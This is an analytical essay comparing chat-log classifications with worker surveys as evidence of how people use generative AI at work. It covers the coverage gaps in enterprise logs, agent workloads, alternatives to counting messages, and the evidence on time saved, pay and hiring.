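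This matters when researchers use the labels to infer which occupations use AI. Suppose a hundred accountants, teachers and nurses each ask a chatbot to improve a paragraph. The classifier labels all hundred conversations as editing, and a researcher who looks up editing in O\*NET will attribute them to editors and a few similar occupations. Bick and colleagues name four recent labour-market studies that used occupation shares built this way, and conclude that such shares are probably inaccurate.

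They support their diagnosis by comparing the gaps in each direction. The ten largest gaps account for at least 96% of the squared difference among activities that are more common in the logs than in the survey, but only about two-thirds among activities that are less common in the logs, where many small gaps make up the rest. We would expect this pattern if a few generic labels absorbed conversations that belong to many specific ones.

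An activity's share of the logs can exceed its share of the survey by 20 percentage points or more, but it can't fall short by more than 4.1 points, because the survey's largest activity has a share of 4.1%. We should expect this asymmetry in any comparison between a concentrated source and a spread-out one. It would appear whether the logs were concentrated because of bad labels or because people really do use chatbots mostly for a few things.

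Microsoft's two studies offer a better test because their classification methods are nearly the same, apart from smaller models and a shorter list of candidate activities in the workplace study. Editing was 1.6% of user goals in Bing Copilot and 22% in Copilot Chat, while gathering information was 23.2% in Bing Copilot and 2% in Copilot Chat. If the classifier defaulted to "editing" whenever the user's job was unknown, it should have done so for both products. The labels seem to reflect what people type, which differs between a search engine's chatbot and an assistant beside a Word document.

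The objection from Bick and colleagues is therefore strong against using chat labels to work out whose work AI is doing, but much weaker against the finding that people use office assistants largely for editing. The label is generic because improving a text is a generic activity, and for many purposes the activity is the useful thing to know. Bick and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers sort chats by basic activity instead of by O\*NET's detailed tasks.

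### What workers can tick

The survey lets workers report using AI for editing only if editing is among the ten activities it shows them, and for most occupations it isn't.

By a rough estimate from the published figures, only about 30 of the nearly 14,000 workers surveyed, or one in 500, ticked editing as part of their job and so had the chance to report using AI for it. Editing has a 45% adoption rate in the survey, more than twice the average for all tasks, but accounts for only 0.1% of AI uses. It must therefore make up about 0.04% of all the job activities that workers ticked, at an average of 4.7 per worker. Because the 0.1% is rounded, the true number of workers could be anywhere from about 15 to 45. Anyone else who used AI to fix a document had to tick another activity or nothing.

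Some respondents may have ticked the survey's largest item, "Direct organizational operations, activities, or procedures". This task is part of the occupations of 43% of workers, and a third of the workers who do it use AI for it. A manager who has AI polish a memo about new shift times could reasonably tick this box. The survey then records only which part of the job AI was used for, while a log of the same exchange records only the editing. "Direct organizational operations" is at least as vague a description of AI use as "editing".

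An earlier wave of the same survey shows how much the list matters. In August 2024, before the O\*NET questions existed, the researchers showed people who had used AI in the past week a list of ten basic activities and asked which ones they had used it for at work. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) gives the results:

| Basic activity at work | Share of AI users who ticked it |
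|---|---|
| Written communications | 57% |
| Looking up facts | 49% |
| Documentation and instructions | 48% |
| Summaries, translation and interpretation | 47% |
| Administrative work | 46% |
| Coding | 42% |
| Analysing or visualising data | 37% |
| Helping customers or colleagues | 30% |
| Coming up with ideas | 30% |
| Tutoring and other education | 25% |

Writing and looking things up rank highest in the survey, much as they do in the workplace logs. A year later, the researchers showed respondents from the same panel a different list, and writing almost disappeared from the results.

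Like user reach in ChatGPT Enterprise, these percentages also count the people who used AI for something at least once in a week. More than half of ChatGPT Enterprise's weekly users did documentation or technical writing, compared with 48% for documentation in the survey. The populations, dates and definitions differ, so the closeness is partly luck. Still, it suggests that a survey and a log can give reasonably similar results when both count people and use basic activities.

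The 2024 answers are spread much more evenly than messages are. They add up to more than 400%, so the typical user ticked about four boxes, and the most popular item received only 14% of all ticks. A tick for coding could mean one question or a week of programming.

### Would the result hold for enterprise logs?

All three sets of logs in the comparison come from consumer products. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data exclude employer accounts, and Bing Copilot is a public chatbot. Bick and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released data on enterprise use, which their comparison does not include. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for Copilot Chat or ChatGPT Enterprise.

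The closest published figure comes from Counts and colleagues, who found a correlation of −0.01 between an activity's share of Copilot Chat use and its share of work in the labour market. Their test uses ω alone, without adoption rates, so it can't show how well the logs match the uses that workers report.

Published numbers make a low correlation between the survey and Copilot Chat almost certain, and it would mostly reflect the treatment of editing again. Editing alone makes up 22% of user goals in Copilot Chat, as much as the survey's ten largest activities combined. The squared gap for editing would be about 0.048 (0.219 × 0.219), more than the 0.045 that Bick and colleagues found for all 332 activities in OpenAI's data.

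Private questions should distort the comparison with surveys less in enterprise logs, because employees mostly use the assistant for work. More importantly, an employer's workspace often holds the user's job title, which consumer classifiers lack. A classifier could look up the activities of that occupation and choose among them. Microsoft and OpenAI describe using job titles to group their results, not to choose the labels, so nobody knows how well this would work on their data.

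Knowing users' job titles may help less than one would hope. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* had the occupational group of each ChatGPT Business user and still classified about 61% of work messages as generic. Bick and colleagues cite that study as one that takes their objection into account, because it treats editing as common to many jobs instead of assigning it to editors. But even if a reader knows that the sender sells insurance, a message asking for a shorter email may not show what the email is for.

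### Do executives or junior staff use AI more?

In the survey, 80% of chief executives use generative AI for their jobs, compared with 45% of all workers in the latest wave. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that managers in the 2024 waves were already using AI more than their tasks' exposure to it would predict.

OpenAI writes in *From assistance to execution* (2026) that many surveys have reported more AI use among leaders, but that data from millions of conversations "finds the opposite". Early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. In the underlying paper, Chatterji and colleagues found that early-career staff sent eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer than average.

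These findings aren't opposites. The survey figure is the share of people who use AI, and the OpenAI figure is the number of messages from people who already do. An invented company shows how both can be true:

| | Executives | Early-career staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50 | 200 |
| Share who use the assistant in a week | 80% | 40% |
| Active users | 40 | 80 |
| Messages per active user | 15 | 28 |
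| Messages per employee | 12 | 11.2 |

Executives here are twice as likely as early-career employees to use the assistant, but early-career users send 13 more messages each, so the two groups send almost the same number of messages per employee. Chatterji and colleagues can't calculate adoption rates from their data, and they warn that comparing message counts ignores differences in who becomes a user. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include this warning.

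The logs also give some evidence that the surveys are right about leaders. At the average firm in OpenAI's data, executives account for about 10% of weekly active users and early-career staff for 7%. Few companies have more executives than early-career staff, so executives must be more likely to use the assistant, unless the sample is full of tiny firms or job titles are missing much more often for early-career staff. This is only suggestive, because many users' titles are missing or unclear.

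Message counts may also understate what executives do with AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that executives make relatively more use of it for topic overviews, facts and figures, and legal and financial questions, while early-career workers more often use it to produce something. Many people use AI for overviews and for legal and financial questions, but these uses take few messages. An executive who settles three questions in three messages and a trainee who takes 20 messages to finish one report differ mainly in the number of messages per task. Counting tasks instead of messages would shrink or reverse the gap between them.

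Surveys and enterprise logs also cover different leaders. Chief executives in the survey are people who gave that as their occupation and were paid between $1.65 and $2.75 to fill in an online questionnaire. Many of them probably run very small businesses and do their own writing, research and bookkeeping. Executives in OpenAI's logs work for organisations that bought a central AI workspace, and may have staff to do that work. The survey's 80% figure is a good reason to doubt that leaders avoid AI, but a poor estimate for executives at large companies.

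### How accurately do people report their own use?

All of this assumes that people answer surveys accurately, and evidence from other technologies suggests they often don't. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged digital media use. The two correlated only moderately, and self-reports were rarely accurate.

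*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' survey answers with usage data they had requested from TikTok and donated. For about 60% of users, the time they actually spent fell within the range they had chosen, give or take 25%. By the same standard, 74% were right about how often they used the app. But the correlation between answers and logs was low to moderate for both measures, so the answers are a poor guide to which of two people uses the app more.

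Few studies have linked self-reports to logs for AI chatbots, and the people in them are students, teachers or volunteers rather than office workers. The most informative is by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They had 211 undergraduates learn about a technical topic and write an essay, and let some of them use ChatGPT on accounts that recorded the conversations. What students said they had used it for matched the logs fairly well, except for writing:

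| Use of ChatGPT | Students who reported it | Students whose logs contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% |

Poor memory is an unlikely cause, since the experiment lasted about a week. Students may have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot wrote part of their essay, even though the rules allowed it, or they may not have thought of a quick rewording as editing. Employees could have similar reasons to play down AI's share in their writing. Such underreporting would shift survey results in the same direction as the gap that Bick and colleagues found, but it is far too small to explain that gap. In the logs, 1.6 to 1.7 times as many students wrote with AI as said they did, while OpenAI's logs and the survey differ by a factor of about 150.

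People also seem to be bad at judging which use is their most frequent. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) drew on chat histories donated by 52 people, about 140,000 messages in all. It looked at personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship, and at whether users asked the AI for a verdict or for help in reaching their own. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use. A survey is probably the wrong tool for ranking uses by frequency, which logs do well.

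Logs can be less reliable than surveys for showing who used a product. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) describes a survey of teachers in Sierra Leone that was linked to the records of a chatbot they could use. Self-reported AI use was higher than the use in the records, but 40% of the teachers in the final survey said they had shared their phones with other teachers who wanted to use the chatbot. A teacher who borrowed a phone every week would truthfully report using AI but would not appear in the records as a user.

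The way people fill in forms may also affect the finding that the person matters more than the task. Workers who use AI see a list of their own activities and tick the ones it helps with. Someone who tends to tick most boxes would look like a broad adopter, and someone in a hurry would look like a narrow one. Bick and colleagues drop people who answer very fast, but this doesn't correct for the tendency to tick most boxes.

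Surveys can agree closely on how many workers use generative AI but less closely on how often they use it. In December 2024, Bick and colleagues put the questions from their own survey into a separate online survey with a different panel. The separate survey found that 27.1% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26.5% in the original. It also found that 6.6% of workers had used it every workday in the past week, about a quarter fewer than the 9.0% in the original.

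Even a survey's basic estimate of how many people use AI at work depends on how researchers process the answers. The St. Louis Fed's 2024 article put the share at 28% in August 2024, but Bick and colleagues now give 33% for the same month. This five-point revision is nearly half the size of the rise they report from August 2024 to May 2026.

No study appears to have directly compared what employees say about their use of a workplace assistant with logs of that use. Employees interviewed for *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of how workers learn to use Copilot, often felt that they were underusing it. *Beyond Training* proposed checking such impressions against usage records, including how often each person used Copilot and how many of its features. A company that administers its own assistant could do this, because it has the logs and can ask its employees.

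## What work do chat records leave out?

In one day, an analyst might click a button in Teams to summarize a meeting, draft a client note on a personal ChatGPT account, ask Copilot Chat to shorten an email, and set an agent to build a spreadsheet model. The Copilot Chat log for that day would contain only the request about the email. It wouldn't show whether the analyst sent the shortened version, and it wouldn't include a colleague who used no AI.

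### People and firms without the product

Even where an employer has paid for an assistant, many employees don't use it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of over 6,000 workers at 56 large firms, reported in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Firms could buy only a few Copilot licences at the time, so a random draw decided who got one. In an average week, 38% of the workers with a licence used it. The average was 75% at one firm and 9% at another.

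The trial later grew to 66 firms and 7,137 workers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that one in ten licence holders never used Copilot in about six months, while 1.6% used it every week. A worker's firm explains about 26% of the variation in how often people used it. The worker's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents explain 12%, and their industry explains under 5%. Two banks with the same licences can therefore produce very different logs because of factors the logs don't record, such as training or a manager's enthusiasm.

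User reach is a share of active users, so it leaves out staff who don't use the assistant. If 38% of staff open the assistant in a week and half of those use it for documentation, only 19% of staff have used it for documentation that week. Weekly use is probably higher now than in the trial, which ended in 2024, but this calculation still requires the number of licence holders as well as the log.

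Whole firms are missing too, and they differ a good deal from the ones in the data. The gap in revenue that Chatterji and colleagues found between American public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise and the rest extends to assets, market value and research spending:

| Median in 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other public companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Total assets | $4,394 million | $668 million |
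| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

In a given year, companies in the top quarter by revenue were about 7 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise than the others, and those in the top 5% about 10 points more likely. The true gaps must be larger, because the researchers kept only a random sample of the adopters to protect commercially sensitive information, but did not reduce the non-adopters in the same way. They don't disclose the fraction of adopters they kept, but if it was half, the 7-point gap would really be about 14 points.

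Some of the "other" companies surely use AI from Microsoft, Anthropic or Google. If these tend to be the larger ones, as seems likely, the table understates the differences between firms with and without an assistant. The table also covers only public companies, so it can't show how adoption varies among start-ups and small private firms, where the pattern could be different.

Among the adopters, however, larger companies have fewer weekly users, messages and tokens per employee. The ChatGPT Enterprise logs are therefore weighted towards big companies, but cover a smaller share of the staff there than at smaller companies.

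### AI inside other software

Counts and colleagues studied Copilot Chat and left out what Copilot does directly in an email or a document. The trial gives an idea of how much that is. Copilot in Teams was the most used part of the product, followed by Outlook, the chat window, and Word, Excel and PowerPoint combined, which were about level with each other. Chat made up under a quarter of the total across these four, though the total can count the same worker more than once. Chat has grown a lot since 2024, so its share may well be higher now.

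The omission also distorts the mix of tasks. People in the trial used Copilot most in meetings, yet "Meeting Management" accounts for no more than 2% of chat messages in any of the 20 job groups that Counts and colleagues examined. In Teams, Copilot can transcribe a call, list the follow-up items and tell a latecomer what was discussed in the last ten minutes, all outside the chat window. Chat records also undercount summaries, which make up 2% to 7% of messages in each job group, because they leave out those people create with the summary button in Outlook.

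The work that chat records leave out varies between companies. Dillon and colleagues found that Copilot users at firms with few other users were more likely to use it in Outlook and less likely to use it in Teams. They suggest that Copilot is more useful in Teams when several colleagues have it. A company's chat log may therefore miss mostly email summaries in the first year and mostly meeting notes later.

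Programming is probably the largest category of work that has moved from chat to other software, if coders have switched to assistants in their coding tools, as Counts and colleagues suspect.

Companies also build language models into their own products through the API, and the ChatGPT Enterprise study excludes this use. According to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens through the API, and nearly 200 had passed a trillion. Technology companies mostly use the API for assistants and search in their products. Finance companies often start with customer support because it is a large, measurable cost.

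Chat records can be misleading about customer support because they leave out calls that AI handles without an employee typing anything. In one example from OpenAI's report, the telephone version of Intercom's AI agent, which answers customers' questions for other businesses, resolves 53% of calls from start to finish. This is a vendor's success story and not a typical result. Responding to customer problems makes up 0.7% of user goals in Copilot Chat, and a support centre could automate half its calls without adding to that figure.

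### Personal and unapproved tools

Employees also do their employer's work on accounts the employer doesn't run. By a rough calculation, most of the work people did with ChatGPT in 2025 probably went through personal accounts. OpenAI had more than 7 million ChatGPT workplace seats in December 2025. Even if each seat's user had sent 20 messages a day, which is a generous assumption, the total would have been about 140 million. Six months earlier, people were sending about 716 million work messages a day from personal accounts, according to OpenAI's study of consumer use.

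That is a very high upper limit on unapproved use, because the 716 million include messages from freelancers, shop owners and employees whose companies let them use whatever they like. Researchers can only separate these groups from unapproved users by asking people.

The most careful survey is Danish. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with Statistics Denmark to question 25,000 workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations that suit chatbots well, such as accountants, software developers and teachers. They grouped the answers by what the employer did:

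| Employer's approach | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, no company chatbot, no training | About 40% | About 7% |
| Encouragement, a company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

The 40% figure is good evidence that many people use AI at work without help from their employer, but weaker evidence that they use it secretly. An employer with no policy may not mind, and "have used" includes people who tried ChatGPT once. The gap between 40% and 7% suggests that most of these people were occasional users, so they may account for few messages.

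The sampling is much better than in an online panel, because Statistics Denmark drew workplaces from official registers and then invited the relevant staff. But only a little over a fifth of the 115,000 people invited replied. Chatbot users may have been more willing to reply, which would raise the 40%. People breaking a company ban had a reason to deny using chatbots, which would lower the figure. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

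*The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose* (Webster, 2026), a column about a consumer survey by the trade publisher PYMNTS, reports that 78% of people whose employer gives them an AI platform also use it for personal tasks. This survey is less relevant here because it covers personal use that appears in the employer's logs, not work missing from them. Its result is compatible with the estimate that only about 10% of Copilot Chat use is personal, since someone who asked a single question about a holiday would count toward the 78%.

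The PYMNTS survey also found that 53% of American workers use AI for their jobs. At about the same time, Bick and colleagues found that 45% use generative AI for theirs. If surveys differ by eight points on use that people have no reason to hide, a survey figure for forbidden use should be treated as a rough estimate.

### Work that agents do

Codex began as a coding agent and now also drafts documents and analyses data. It produced 64% of the output tokens of OpenAI's enterprise customers in June 2026, but a minority of users may account for that share. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex produced nearly the same share, 63.3%, across OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans, though only 17.3% of active users on those plans had used it in the previous 28 days.

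The two percentages together give a sense of how intensively this minority used it:

(63.3 / 17.3) / (36.7 / 100) ≈ 10

The average Codex user received about ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average active user received from ChatGPT. OpenAI says this is because agents' tasks are longer and have more steps, so the 64% reflects task size as well as how often people use Codex.

Averages behave oddly when a few people account for most of the output:

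| Organisational users | Codex's share of the average user's tokens | Codex's share of all the group's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Legal staff | 1.9% | 17.6% |

Both columns are correct. In a group of ten engineers, for example, seven might only chat and receive 1,000 tokens each, while the other three each get 2,000 tokens from chat and 18,000 from Codex. Codex supplies 90% of the tokens for three engineers and none for seven, so its average share per engineer is 27%. But it supplies 54,000 of the group's 67,000 tokens, or 81%. The 27% is the better guide to how engineers work, and the 81% to where the group's AI-written text and code come from.

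Leaving out agents also changes the mix of tasks a study finds. In its *Enterprise signals* data, OpenAI found that coding and operating computer systems or agents make up nearly 75% of agentic messages, while writing leads in ChatGPT. Even in design teams, almost 60% of agentic messages are about coding. If tokens were split between tasks in the same way as messages, coding and operations through Codex would account for nearly half of all output tokens at these customers (0.64 × 0.75). The actual split surely differs somewhat, but describing enterprise AI as mainly a writing aid would clearly miss a lot of its use.

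OpenAI also reports that between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments and fivefold in engineering. The legal figure is so high mostly because few lawyers were using Codex in February. In June, Codex still accounted for under 2% of the average legal user's tokens.

Chat and agent use also overlap. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in one week of June 2026 used an external tool, such as a web search or a program. Chat logs therefore contain some agent-like work, and many exchanges with Codex are just conversation.

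### What could replace the message as a unit?

Counting messages worked tolerably when most messages asked for an answer of a few paragraphs. It breaks down when one message can start an hour of work. In this invented example, one employee sends twelve messages to reword emails, and another sends a single request for an agent to build a sales dashboard:

| What the researcher counts | Emails | Dashboard | Dashboard's share |
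|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Messages | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Output tokens | 3,000 | 60,000 | 95% |
| Time a skilled person would need | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 92% |

Real comparisons vary in the same way. In June 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's enterprise customers by use generated 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as middle-ranked firms, up from 2.6 times in January. In OpenAI's December 2025 report, the 95th-percentile firm sent only about twice as many messages per seat as the median firm. The definitions and dates differ, but agents spread quickly between the two measurements, and their long outputs probably explain much of the wider gap. Manufacturing ranks first of eight industries for intensity of ChatGPT use, but at or near the bottom for API use.

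Token counts are a poor substitute for message counts. OpenAI calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value", because a short reply can be very valuable. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly output tokens of the median researcher at OpenAI rose more than fiftyfold, but few people, if any, would think the company did fifty times as much research.

Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative, and they tried several alternatives:

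| Measure | How they calculated it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A model estimates how long an experienced person would need for the request | 25.6% of personal-account users made at least one request of over 8 hours in May 2026, up from 2.1% in December |
| Runtime | Hours that a person's agents are active in a day, with overlapping runs added together | 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee, about 71 for the heaviest 1% |
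| Concurrency | The most agents that a person has running at once during a week | 67.4% of organisational users never had two running at once, against 10.7% of OpenAI staff |
| Reuse | Share of weekly users who call on a "skill", a saved set of instructions | 30.4% of organisational users, 96.2% of OpenAI staff |

Runtime has the same weakness as tokens, since it rises when an agent is slow. Concurrency and reuse reflect habits more than the amount of work done. Complexity comes closest to what economists want, because it puts a reworded email and a sales dashboard on the same scale. Researchers could use it to report the share of delegated hours, rather than messages, that goes to analysis or writing.

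The model estimates the time from the request, so an eight-hour task still counts as eight hours if the agent fails at it. The share of people with at least one long request also rises when people make more requests, even if the requests don't get longer. The figures come from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, so they don't describe office use.

Researchers would also have to sample differently. Johnston and colleagues found that the first message in a Codex thread is more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People assign the big job at the start and then send corrections. Microsoft's method labels one random message per conversation, so it would often pick a correction and record a day's work as a small edit. For agents, it makes more sense to label the whole task, including everything the user says about it.

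Agent hours are another possible measure. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compared the hours worked by the company's interactive AI agents with those worked by its employees, and by August the ratio was six to one. That ratio is easy to understand, but an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write. Presumably much of it goes unread, and some employees now build tools to monitor their agents instead.

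### Time saved

A chat log ends with the assistant's last reply, so it doesn't show whether the employee pasted the text into a report, spent twenty minutes fixing it or forgot about it.

In OpenAI's December 2025 survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, ChatGPT Enterprise users estimated that they saved an average of 40 to 60 minutes per active day, and 75% of the workers said that AI had improved the speed or quality of their output. These results are self-reported, and OpenAI sells the product. People who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits, OpenAI's measure of computing consumed, as people who reported saving none. Heavier use may save more time, or people whose jobs suit AI may both use it more and gain more from it.

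Anthropic had a model estimate from conversations how long tasks would take with and without Claude. *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports the result as up to 1.8% of extra annual growth in American labour productivity over a decade. Anthropic called this an upper bound, partly because the real gain depends on how long people spend checking the output. Transcripts record hardly any of that time.

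The Copilot trial avoids both problems, because the researchers measured behaviour and a random draw decided who had the product. Microsoft's software recorded when people read emails, joined meetings and edited documents, without the content. In the first Dillon paper, workers with a licence spent 12.3 fewer minutes a week reading email than the control group, a fall of 7%. Only some of them used it, so the effect on actual users must be larger. If a licence does nothing for people who ignore it, the effect on users is roughly:

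12.3 minutes / 0.38 ≈ 32 minutes

A fuller version of this calculation in the paper gives an estimate of 31 minutes, or 18% of reading time. Regular users also finished Word documents almost a day sooner, down from an average of seven and a half days. They spent no less time in meetings, even though they used Copilot most there.

The later paper reports a much larger saving. People who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. The difference between the papers comes largely from what the researchers timed. The earlier paper counted minutes spent reading individual messages, about 2.8 hours a week. The later one counted whole Outlook sessions, including short gaps between emails, which took up 11.7 hours a week. The average saving across everyone given a licence was 1.3 hours a week, which is the more useful figure for an employer deciding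 whether to buy licences for everybody.

Neither version of the trial could measure the quality of the work. Workers didn't write noticeably more documents or take on new kinds of task, at least in the first months. The typical participant had only one close colleague with a licence, so the trial can't show what happens when a whole team changes how it works.

### Pay, revenue and hiring

Time saved could show up later in pay, hours worked or company results. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their Danish survey to official records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Two years after its release, they found no average effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains.

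The reported savings may still have been real. About 85% of users said they put the time into other tasks, so there was no reason for their hours to fall, and wages respond slowly. Chatbots had also created entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, for about 17% of users whose employers had chatbot initiatives and about 8% of those whose employers didn't. A saving of 1.3 hours in a 40-hour week is only about 3%, so even if it raised pay, most of the effect could fall within the margin of error.

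For companies, the closest thing to a test is a set of regressions by Chatterji and colleagues. Among public companies that used ChatGPT Enterprise, they looked for a link between revenue per employee and four measures of how intensively the company used it, which were messages per employee, weekly users per employee, output tokens per employee, and messages per active user. None of the links was statistically significant. The estimate for output tokens was 0.036 with a standard error of 0.094, which is compatible with a clearly positive or a clearly negative relationship. The regressions therefore don't establish whether a link exists.

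OpenAI's report also doesn't test whether using AI makes companies more money. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question*, points out that the revenue figures date from before employees started using ChatGPT. The regressions therefore test whether companies that already earned more per employee later used ChatGPT more. In a simpler comparison with 2025 results, Chatterji and colleagues found that the companies using it most had higher revenue and market value per employee, even after adjusting for industry and size. Forlini notes that these companies may just have the most to spend.

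The most favourable evidence on output comes from inside an AI company. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they took up new AI tools. Because the study followed the same people over time, this rise can't be explained by better workers adopting the tools first. But employees may have taken up a tool when they had a busy quarter ahead, and few companies have staff so used to AI.

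Anthropic has also interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) describe the results in *Working with AI*, which has the same title as Microsoft's Bing study. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often meant reorganising jobs around it. Chat logs don't record a company's decision not to advertise a vacancy, so interviews are a good way to find out about reduced hiring.

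Interviews are a bad way to find out whether AI is the cause of reduced junior hiring. In the Danish data, employment of early-career workers also fell in occupations exposed to AI, but the employers that had adopted chatbots weren't driving the fall. A manager at one of those employers could still have truthfully told an interviewer that the company had hired fewer juniors since it brought in AI. The Danish records end in December 2024, before agents were common, and Anthropic's interviews appeared almost two years later, so AI may well have started to affect hiring in between. But the interviews can't show whether it did, because all 58 companies use Claude and there is no comparison group that doesn't.
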